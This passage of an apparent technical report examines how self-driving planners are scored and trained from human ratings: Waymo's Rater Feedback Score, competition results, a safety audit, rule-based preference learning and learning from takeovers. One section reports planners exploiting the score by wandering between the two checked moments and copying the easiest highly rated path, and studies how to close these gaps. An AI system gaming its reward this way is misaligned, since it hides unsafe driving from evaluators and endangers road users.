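Raters could also move back and forth through the recording and compare each path with what other road users did next. This helps them notice hazards that a short clip wouldn't show, but it may also lead them to judge the outcome instead of the decision. The recording also can't show how other road users would have reacted to a path the car didn't take.

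*WOD-E2E* gives no figure for agreement between raters and doesn't say whether more than one person scored each path. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between an 8 and a 9 would remain if a second person rated the same paths. Waymo released ratings for only the 479 validation recordings. It keeps the ratings for the 1,505 test recordings private to score competition entries, and the other 2,037 recordings have no ratings.

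### From three ratings to a score for any path

A planner will rarely produce one of the three rated paths exactly. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives a new path the rating of a similar one, and lowers it as the distance between them grows. It compares their positions at two times, three and five seconds ahead. If the rated path starts at 40 km/h or more, the allowed distance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. At lower speeds the allowance shrinks, down to half these values below 5 km/h. The formula is

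score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance, in whichever direction the result is larger. At each of the two times, the new path gets the highest score that any of the three rated paths gives it. RFS is the average of the two scores, or 4 if the average is lower than that.

If a path is 1.2 times the allowed distance from a path rated 10, d is 1.2 and the score is 10 × 0.1^(1.2 − 1), or about 6.3. The table's scores hold when d is the same at both times and no other rated path is nearby.

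| Distance ÷ allowed distance | Sideways distance at five seconds, 40 km/h or more | Score near a path rated 10 | Score near a path rated 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | up to 1.80 m | 10 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 1.98 m | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 2.16 m | 6.3 | 4 |
| 1.3 | 2.34 m | 5.0 | 4 |
| 1.4 or more | 2.52 m or more | 4 | 4 |

Because the minimum score is 4, the score doesn't show how bad a path is. A path that moves harmlessly into an empty lane scores 4 if none of the three rated paths goes there, and so does a path that hits a pedestrian. A path that exactly follows one rated 0 also scores 4.

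This can give risky driving a higher average score than cautious driving. In an invented example, a planner can't tell two kinds of scene apart. A brisk path scores 10 in one kind but hits someone in the other, while a cautious path scores 9 in both. If a crash scored 0, the brisk path would have the higher average only if fewer than 10% of the scenes were dangerous. With the floor at 4, it has the higher average until about 17% of the scenes are dangerous.

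A dangerous path can also score well if it stays within the allowed distance of a well-rated one. If the top-rated path scores 10 and leaves a cyclist 1.5 metres of room, a path at 40 km/h that leaves only 60 centimetres also scores 10. So does a path that stops 2 metres past the line at a pedestrian crossing when the top-rated path stops 1 metre short of it.

RFS also scores a planner's path without a car driving it, so small errors cannot build into larger ones during the test. Waymo's researchers chose this kind of test because realistic simulation of the cameras would cost too much. To check RFS, they made three successive changes that they expected to improve a planner, such as adding cameras, and its score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. That is encouraging, but they do not report asking raters to score the planners' own paths, which would have been a more direct check.

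### Poutine against AutoVLA

In Waymo's 2025 competition on the dataset, Rowe and colleagues' planner, Poutine, had the highest score, an RFS of 7.99, after reinforcement learning with RFS as the main reward. A similar planner, described by Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *AutoVLA*, scored 7.56. They rewarded it for staying close to the path the recorded car took because they considered the rated data too scarce.

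*WOD-E2E* treats the choice of reward as the main reason why Poutine gained more from reinforcement learning. But the two systems differ in other ways:

| | Poutine | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | The same |
| Driving data | 83 hours from Japan, 11 hours from Waymo | Two other driving datasets and Waymo's |
| Camera images | Three front cameras, current moment | Three front cameras, four moments |
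| Form of the path | Five positions, one per second | Ten standard movements of half a second |
| Main reward | RFS | Average distance to the recorded path |
| Test RFS | 7.99 | 7.56 |

Poutine scored 7.91 before it trained on any ratings, so training on RFS added only 0.08, while Poutine's lead over AutoVLA is 0.43. Most of the lead must come from something else, and the extra driving data is a good candidate. Without the Japanese recordings, the earlier version's score on the validation scenes fell from 8.12 to 7.95, a larger change than reinforcement learning made. A third planner from the same model family, HMVLM, scored 7.74 without reinforcement learning.

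The gain of 0.08 is still notable given fewer than 1,500 ratings, three for each of 479 scenes. In a separate experiment, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of these scenes and saw clear improvement on the other 63. Neither result shows that the planner became safer, because it was evaluated on the same measure that it was trained to improve.

The floor also affects what a planner can learn. Both teams used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several paths for one scene and makes a path more likely if it scores above the group's average. It weights each path by its score minus the average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With scores of 10, 8, 4 and 4, the weights are +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. If one path that scored 4 is a harmless detour and the other is a crash, training discourages both equally. If every sampled path scores 4, none is above the average, so the planner learns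 nothing from a scene it handles badly.

### Training directly on the score

A fairer test would change only the reward. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) partly did this in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They retrained AutoVLA and three other planners on Waymo's driving data only, then trained all four further with an RFS reward. AutoVLA's score on 100 held-out scenes rose from 6.74 to 6.79, and the others gained between 0.09 and 0.32. AutoVLA's starting score was lower than its competition score, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that AutoVLA lost mainly because of its reward.

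Lu and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the planners' sampled paths. Each planner had learned from one recorded path per scene, so its samples showed much the same manoeuvre and got nearly the same score. Even the best of 128 samples from these planners scored lower on average than the recorded path, which scored 8.13. Their planner, DIAL, samples two paths for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lane or slowing down. Its score on the 100 scenes rose from 7.70 to 8.21.

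That figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the version of the planner that scored best on those same 100 scenes. The gain was also much larger on scenes the planner had trained on. If the published scores are plain averages over scenes, the planner's score rose by about 1.5 points on the 338 training scenes and 0.5 on the rest.

The paper describes two ways a planner can exploit RFS. Because the score checks only two moments, the car can wander between them without lowering its score, and because it counts only the best match, the planner can learn whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. In a variant of DIAL that sampled one intention per scene, the score kept rising on training scenes, to 8.16, but fell on the other scenes after peaking at 7.86. This is the over-optimisation described earlier, although 338 scenes are also few enough for a planner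 to memorise.

Lu and colleagues changed the training reward to close both gaps. Replacing the best match with an average over the three rated paths, weighted towards the higher ratings, raised the peak score from 7.99 to 8.15. Checking the path every second made no difference on its own (7.97). But the final test still used the standard RFS, which checks the path only at three and five seconds, so it couldn't have measured whether the drive was smoother in between.

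### An audit of high-scoring planners

On the validation scenes, the version of Poutine before reinforcement learning scored 8.12, almost the same as the recorded path. In the June 2026 preprint *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues asked people a different question and came to a much less favourable view of the planner's driving than these similar scores suggest.

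Their method, FluidTest, draws two paths over the camera images, the planner's and the recorded one, which they call the expert's. People then judge whether the planner's path adds a threat that the expert's lacks, answering yes, no or not sure. The researchers used 151 of the validation scenes, after removing those with an obviously uncertain future, an expert's path at constant speed, or badly calibrated cameras. AI agents sorted the threats into 32 kinds drawn from California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the cases the agents couldn't settle.

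The audit covered two published planners, Poutine and RAP, and VMA, an internal planner the team included as an extra test. It found added threats in 65% of Poutine's paths, 53% of VMA's and 51% of RAP's.

These figures cover much more than dangerous driving. They include a group of threats that the paper calls policy quality, such as drifting sideways for no reason, driving inefficiently and changing lanes without a purpose. The last column of the table estimates how many paths had a threat outside this group. The estimate is calculated from the published rates for each group, assuming that the paper's "quality" column refers to policy quality.

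| Planner | Any added threat | Collision | Right of way | Quality | Any threat other than quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 65% | 17% | 10% | 33% | about 32% |
| VMA | 53% | 16% | 7% | 28% | 25–26% |
| RAP | 51% | 9% | 12% | 29% | 22–25% |

About half of the problems in Poutine's paths therefore concern driving quality. The rest are still worrying because, in one scene in six, people and agents concluded that Poutine's path could lead to a collision that the recorded path avoided.

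### How far the auditors agreed

Five people labelled Poutine's paths, three of them researchers on the project. The researchers' labels had an overlap of 79% and a kappa of 0.71, calculated with a version of kappa for more than two raters. These figures are consistent if all three gave the same answer on 79% of scenes, which would mean that any two of them agreed about 86% of the time on average. The overlap and kappa both exclude scenes marked "not sure", which probably raises them.

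The other two people were less consistent, though the paper gives no kappa for them. They struggled to tell from a line on an image how the car would move. Two of the three researchers had much the same trouble at first, but their labels improved after the team added more worked examples to the guidance. The two outsiders never received that training, so the result doesn't show that only researchers can do the task. It suggests that much of the agreement came from learning a common standard, and people who learn from the same examples can also pick up the same bias.

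Labellers also spent only five to seven seconds on a path on average, which is little time to consider possible future risks as well as visible ones, as the guidance required.

### Why a path can score 10 and still look dangerous

Sun and colleagues sorted the paths into ten groups by RFS and found added threats in 40% of the highest-scoring group. If the groups are the same size, each holds about 15 scenes per planner, so the margin of error for a single planner would be about 25 percentage points. Even the low end of that range, about 15%, would be too high for a measure of safe driving.

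Three of their examples show how this can happen. In one, Poutine fails to yield to a cyclist, and in another, RAP creeps into a junction while the recorded car stays where it is. In both scenes, Waymo's raters had given 10 to a path that did the same thing, so the formula worked as intended and the two groups of people disagreed about the driving. The choice between creeping forward and standing still also made many path pairs in the DriveCritic data ambiguous. In the third example, the formula is at fault. VMA heads for the edge of the road on a bend but gets a 10 because it stays within the allowed distance of a good path.

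The paper doesn't report how often each of these causes applies. To find out, researchers could ask Waymo's raters to score the planners' own paths from 0 to 10. If raters gave a 5 to a path with an RFS of 10, the problem would be the formula or having only three rated paths per scene. If they also gave it a 10, they would be using a different standard from FluidTest's. Having a second set of raters score the same paths would show how much is noise.

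Some of the mismatch comes from FluidTest's question. The recorded path can't add a threat to itself, so it automatically gets a perfect result, while a planner that avoids a risk the expert took gets no credit if it adds another one. Sun and colleagues describe the planners' low scores as a large gap between AI planners and human driving, but the audit didn't score a second human driver, who would also depart from the first one's path in ways that labellers would sometimes call a threat. The expert isn't always a person either, because Waymo's recordings mix manual and autonomous driving.

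The audit provides even less evidence on whether training on ratings makes a planner safer. Rowe and colleagues had not released their code, so the team built its own version of Poutine. Its RFS of 7.89 matches the original's score before training on ratings.

### Do planners fail on the same scenes?

Sun and colleagues' other argument against RFS is that a good measure should pick out scenes that are hard for every planner. The 10% of scenes with the lowest RFS for Poutine and the 10% with the lowest RFS for RAP had only 25% of their scenes in common. The overlap was 56% when they used average distance from the recorded path over five seconds. With FluidTest, Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes in which RAP did. In a separate test of five planners with a rule-based simulator score, the overlap was between 17% and 44%.

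These percentages are hard to compare because the sets differ in size. FluidTest flagged 80 scenes for Poutine in this analysis, more than half of the total, so 53% of RAP's flagged scenes would be among them by chance. The lowest 10% by RFS contains only 16 scenes, so the overlap expected by chance is 11%. The table applies the kappa formula to the paper's counts, treating each planner as a rater that marks scenes as hard or not.

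| Measure | Hard scenes, Poutine and RAP | In both sets | Share of RAP's set | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, worst 10% | 16 and 16 | 9 | 56% | 11% | 0.51 |
| RFS, worst 10% | 16 and 16 | 4 | 25% | 11% | 0.16 |
| Distance, worst 50% | 76 and 76 | 46 | 61% | 50% | 0.21 |
| RFS, worst 50% | 76 and 76 | 53 | 70% | 50% | 0.39 |
| FluidTest threats | 80 and 63 | 46 | 73% | 53% | 0.33 |

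RFS does about as well as FluidTest when their sets are similar in size. It is weaker on the worst 10%, perhaps because the floor gives many very different failures the same score, but four shared scenes out of 16 are little evidence for any conclusion. Sun and colleagues also report the larger sets but argue that a set containing half of the scenes no longer represents rare, hard cases, although FluidTest's own sets are about that large.

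A high overlap isn't always good either. Two planners can have different weaknesses, and a measure that always picked scenes with pedestrians would give 100% overlap without measuring how either planner drove.

### What carmakers have published

Companies that build cars and robotaxis do some of this research, but their benchmark results don't show how they train the vehicles they put on the road. Waymo published its ratings as a test for other researchers. Lu and several colleagues work for the carmaker Li Auto, and their paper reports results on Waymo's recordings.

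The carmaker Xiaomi has also published a way to train planners without human ratings. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on labels from three automatic sources. A simulator checked for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, and a simple rule checked whether the car went the way it was told to. A large vision-language model scored legality as 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised three planners' scores on a rule-based test by 1.2 to 1.6 points out of 100.

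Automatic labels are cheaper than human ratings and can cover bad driving that a fleet rarely records. Chen and colleagues created extra examples of mistakes for this purpose, but their reward model still wrongly predicted whether a path would cause a collision about one time in five. It was 98% accurate on legality, but the labels for that test appear to come from the same kind of vision-language model that supplied the training labels. If that model regularly misses half-hidden traffic lights, the reward model can learn the same mistake and still score perfectly on the test.

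## How can a controller be protected from wrong labels?

Filters for suspect labels tend to keep an error that most raters share, because the reward model learns to predict it. Since some labels will stay wrong, designers can also limit their effect on the car. They can set certain rules before anyone compares clips, make the car cautious where the learned reward is uncertain, or learn from moments when a human driver took control on the road.

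### Rules that preferences cannot override

Drivers sometimes prefer to roll slowly past a stop sign, although the law requires a full stop. *A Preference Learning Approach to Develop Safe and Personalizable Autonomous Vehicles*, by Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, gives this as an example of a preference a car should not learn. The final version, *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), describes a method that starts from written traffic rules and uses comparisons only to rank driving that obeys them.

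The researchers write the rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as speed and position. The logic gives every drive a *robustness score*, which is positive if the drive obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. For a simple condition, the score is the margin. If a car has to stay behind a line, a car 3 metres short of it scores 3 and a car 1 metre past it scores −1. Longer rules combine these scores:

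- "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the higher.
- "Always A" takes the lowest score over the whole drive.
- "At some point A" takes the highest score over the whole drive.

The weighted version of the logic multiplies each part's score by a positive weight before taking the lowest or highest result. Learning means choosing these weights so that preferred drives get higher scores.

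Suppose the rule for a stop sign is that the car must always stay behind the line, always brake at less than 10 metres per second squared, and at some point stop completely. A car's speed can't fall below zero, so a full stop has a margin of 0, and every legal drive would score 0 at best. Karagulle and colleagues therefore treat stopping as a yes-or-no condition. A full stop counts as plus infinity, so that the score depends only on the other margins, and anything else counts as minus infinity.

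| Drive | Margin to the line (m) | Margin on braking (m/s²) | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 4 and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm stop, well short of the line | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gentle stop, close to the line | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Gentle stop, past the line | −1 | 7 | −1 | −4 |
| No full stop | any | any | −∞ | −∞ |

Equal weights rank the firm stop first, while weights of 4 and ½ suit a passenger who prefers gentle braking. The smaller weight on braking makes it matter more, because the lowest product decides the score. But no weights can rank a drive that crosses the line above one that doesn't, because the weights are positive and multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. If a rater prefers the drive that crosses the line, no weights can fit her label, and the algorithm looks for those that fit as many of the other labels as possible.

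### Tests at a stop sign and a crossing

Eight people in a stop-sign test and eight in a test with a pedestrian on a crossing compared 50 pairs of legal simulated drives. The researchers tried 1,000 random sets of rule weights on 35 of the pairs, used the best set to predict the other 15, and repeated this with ten random splits. Fixing the rules in advance did not reduce accuracy: the weighted rules predicted 77.0% of the held-out answers at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing, compared with 75.7% and 88.4% for a Bradley–Terry model.

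For one stop-sign participant, Karagulle and colleagues also paired legal drives with illegal ones. A Bradley–Terry model trained only on legal drives ranked the legal drive higher in just 40% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing, even though its inputs included the ordinary robustness score. If the participant liked stopping close to the line, for example, the model could have learned that lower scores are better and extended that pattern to the negative scores of illegal drives. The weighted rules ranked the legal drive higher every time, but this result is mathematically guaranteed. After training on 50 legal–illegal pairs as well, the Bradley–Terry model ranked the legal drive higher 87% of the time, and another standard classifier improved from 31% to 100%. Ordinary preference learning can therefore pick up a rule from examples, but it needs examples of people breaking the rule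 and gives no guarantee.

The researchers then tried to ask fewer questions, because even 50 pairs could be overwhelming. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024), eleven people sat in a driving simulator and compared drives that professional racing drivers had recorded in two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and overtaking on a motorway. A program assigned a probability to each of many possible sets of weights. After every answer, it raised the probability of the sets that had predicted that answer, then chose the next question to be as informative as possible. It stopped after 12 questions, or earlier if one set reached a probability of 99%.

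Each participant then compared the program's top-ranked drive with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked and a random one. They agreed with the program's ranking 79% of the time. In simulations where a program answered some of the closer questions at random, the method still found the correct weights in 96 of 100 runs for the crossing and 97 of 100 for overtaking. However, these runs always included the correct weights among the candidates, and nobody tested errors that always lean the same way.

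### What the rules let through

The rules stop any label, random or biased, from making an illegal drive outrank a legal one, but they don't correct mistakes in how raters compare legal drives. In the simulator study, the car had to stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian. If raters wrongly like close passes, the car can still learn to leave 2.1 metres when 4 would be wiser.

A better search for weights doesn't protect a controller from wrong labels. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) replaced random sampling with an exact method, which takes logarithms to turn products of weights into sums that standard optimisation software can handle. The method finds the weights that fit the most comparisons, but a wrong label about legal driving counts as much as a right one. They warn that assuming people prefer safe behaviour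 can be dangerous, even fatal, when those people can't judge safety reliably.

A rule can also make some honest preferences impossible to learn, as Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) show in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*. Suppose a third car stops 2 metres short of the line with a braking margin of 4, between the first two drives in the table. Its margin to the line is larger than the gentle stop's and its braking margin is larger than the firm stop's, so no weights can make it score below both. The weights therefore can't reproduce the ranking of a passenger who prefers either extreme to the compromise. In the paper's own example with four signals, adding a second copy of the rule, joined by "or", made every ranking possible without changing which signals obeyed the rule.

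The guarantee covers only the written rules and depends on the car's measurements. The crossing rule in the 2023 study applies only when a pedestrian is present. If the sensors miss the pedestrian, the car satisfies the rule automatically and a close pass counts as legal. The simulations supplied true positions, so they didn't test this failure.

### Caution where the reward is uncertain

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately, for example from different starting values or on random samples of the same labels. Their predictions are usually similar for situations that many labels cover and differ for unfamiliar ones. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several reward models and used the differences between them to choose which pairs raters should judge next.

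*Pessimistic scoring* uses the disagreement to make the car cautious. It takes the average score and subtracts a penalty for the spread, or simply takes the lowest score. Suppose five models rate two ways of passing a junction:

| Path | Five scores | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus one standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 9, 8, 7, 4, 2 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
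| Slow | 5.2, 5.1, 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The brisk path has the higher average, but the slow one does better on both pessimistic scores. This helps against the overrated manoeuvres that training tends to find. If one model overrates its highest-scoring manoeuvre out of 100 by 2.5, the average of five models with independent errors would overrate its own highest-scoring manoeuvre by only about 1.1. Models trained on the same labels share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

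An ensemble gives little protection against bias in the labels. In the earlier example of a half-hidden cyclist, 70% of raters miss her and prefer the car that keeps its speed, which gives that car a reward lead of about 0.85. If each of five models trains on its own random sample of 10,000 such labels, their estimates of the lead will typically differ by only about 0.02. Subtracting this spread changes almost nothing, and collecting more labels only brings the estimates closer to the same wrong value. Similarly, if raters reverse 20% of labels at random, every model in the ensemble learns much the same shrunken penalty for a crash.

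Disagreement between raters is a different signal from disagreement between models. The 30% of raters who notice the cyclist will disagree with the rest no matter how many labels are collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method of learning a range of scores could in principle detect this disagreement, but they tested it only on language models.

There is little direct evidence from driving. A simulator study by Karagulle and colleagues used many candidate weights instead of an ensemble of neural networks, but it shows that uncertainty can identify some unreliable rewards. Of 21 cases (one person in one scenario), 17 reached the 99% confidence threshold, and people in those cases agreed with the program's ranking 86% of the time. The published averages imply agreement of about 50% in the other four, no better than guessing. A car could fall back on a cautious default when confidence is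 below the threshold. But agreement was also poor in one of the 17 confident cases, and the program's confidence measured how well one set of weights explained a person's answers, not whether that person had noticed every hazard.

Pessimism can also discourage the right response to an emergency. Few clips show a hard swerve around a child, so the models may disagree more about swerving than about braking in lane, even when the car has no room to stop.

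### How a takeover becomes a training signal

When a safety driver takes the wheel, the recording shows what the car was doing, when the driver intervened and what she did instead. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) set out to use all of this information in *Learning from Interventions*. Earlier methods often asked an expert for the right action in every situation the car reached, while the car stayed in control. Experts who couldn't feel the effect of their own commands tended to respond late and then overcorrect.

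Spencer and colleagues let an expert take over the car whenever she wanted. While she leaves it alone, their algorithm treats the car's situation and action as good enough. A takeover marks the situation as bad, and her driving then gives a nearly ideal path back to a good one. The algorithm turns these judgements into limits on the learned value of each action. In real and simulated driving tasks, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth.

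Treating silence as approval makes this method efficient, but it turns every hazard the driver overlooks into a positive example. Takeovers can also be wrong, because a nervous driver may step in unnecessarily and one who trusts the car too much may wait too long. This is one more reason to show people how the car really behaves.

Ren and colleagues dealt with late and unnecessary takeovers on a much larger scale. They collected 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About 36% involved navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles, so many drivers were probably correcting something other than an immediate danger.

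### Correcting late reactions

A car trained to copy a driver's late corrections learns to react late. Ren and colleagues therefore made copies of each human correction that started 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds earlier. At 50 km/h, a correction that starts 2.5 seconds earlier begins 35 metres sooner. They discarded copies whose starting speed or direction differed too much from the car's, and added the planner's 32 proposed paths, with three random variations of each.

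A neural network then learned to score all these paths. For ordinary driving, and for human driving after a takeover, it learned to favour the path closest to the recorded one. If a takeover happened within the next six seconds, the recorded path became a negative example, with the loss

loss = ln(1 + exp(s_recorded − s_others))

where s_recorded is the score of the recorded path and s_others is a kind of average over the alternatives. If the recorded path scores 1 and the alternatives 0.5, the loss is 0.97. If the recorded path drops to −2, the loss is 0.08. This is the Bradley–Terry loss for a label that prefers the alternatives as a group. It doesn't claim that any particular alternative was good, which matters because the car never drove those paths.

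The network could replace a recorded path as a training target only if the path came from the six seconds before a takeover and another path scored more than 0.1 higher. It replaced about a third of the paths in that window. The researchers then trained the planner on the revised targets.

The test scenes were reconstructed from takeovers kept out of training. The planner controlled the car and received newly rendered camera and lidar data, while the other road users followed their recorded paths. The table shows the share of the 587 scenes in which each version of the planner succeeded.

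| Method | All scenes | Cut-ins | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | Unprotected left turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 70.87% | 86.94% | 40.82% | 42.55% |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.30% | 84.90% | 38.78% | 63.83% |
| Revised targets | 81.60% | 92.65% | 51.02% | 72.34% |

The revised targets led to success in 37 more scenes than direct copying. Copying slightly reduced success during cut-ins and when passing obstacles, as one would expect if some recorded corrections were poor examples. The best version still failed in 108 scenes.

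In tests of variations on the method, success was about 75% with a single half-second shift and reached 81% only with all five shifts, so correcting for delay was important. Treating the recorded takeover path as better than the planner's proposal, as an ordinary preference label would, gave 76%. Removing the six-second limit and the 0.1 margin reduced success from 81.39% to 79.36%, about 12 scenes out of 591. This is modest evidence for the simple precaution of letting the learned score override a recorded path only when another path scores clearly higher.

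The study provides less evidence about unnecessary takeovers. Success meant producing a valid path and avoiding collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, so a car that slowed without reason could still pass. All the test scenes also came from takeovers. If drivers regularly intervened when a tight gap was safe, the network would learn to reject such gaps, and this test might not reveal the problem. The negative label is also imprecise, because it covers six seconds of driving, or 83 metres at 50 km/h, and the car may have driven most of that distance well.

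### When most raters miss the cyclist

The three approaches give different results for the half-hidden cyclist. Suppose first that the car's sensors detect her but 70% of raters miss her. A minimum-distance rule ranks any closer pass below every pass that obeys the rule, regardless of the labels. An ensemble trained on those labels would rank the dangerous pass higher, with high confidence. Takeovers help if the safety driver notices the cyclist, or if the cyclist pulls out and forces the driver to react.

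| Protection | Sensors detect the cyclist | Sensors miss her too |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on minimum distance | Rejects the close pass | No effect |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Repeats the raters' mistake if it has plenty of labels | Repeats the raters' mistake |
| Takeovers | Warn if the driver sees her or she pulls out | Warn if the driver sees her or she pulls out |

Takeovers have an advantage over clips here because they can reveal a hazard that nobody saw in time. If the cyclist pulls out and the driver brakes late, the method of Ren and colleagues marks the preceding six seconds as negative. A correction moved 2.5 seconds earlier may begin before the cyclist was visible. The planner can't react to a cyclist it can't see, but it could learn to slow down for the parked van.

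A controller that learns from takeovers may be slow to learn about a rare danger, and someone has to face the danger first. If a cyclist pulls out from behind one van in 1,000, the other 999 passes produce no takeover, and the method of Spencer and colleagues would count them all as good enough. Whether one case in 1,000 justifies slowing down depends on how bad the collision would be, which a takeover doesn't record.

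A designer can instead build the severity into a rule that applies even before the sensors detect the cyclist. It could, for example, require the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. With 10 metres of clear road, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car could go no faster than about 32 km/h. The rule works even when neither the raters nor the sensors have seen the cyclist, but only if the car recognises that the van blocks its view.
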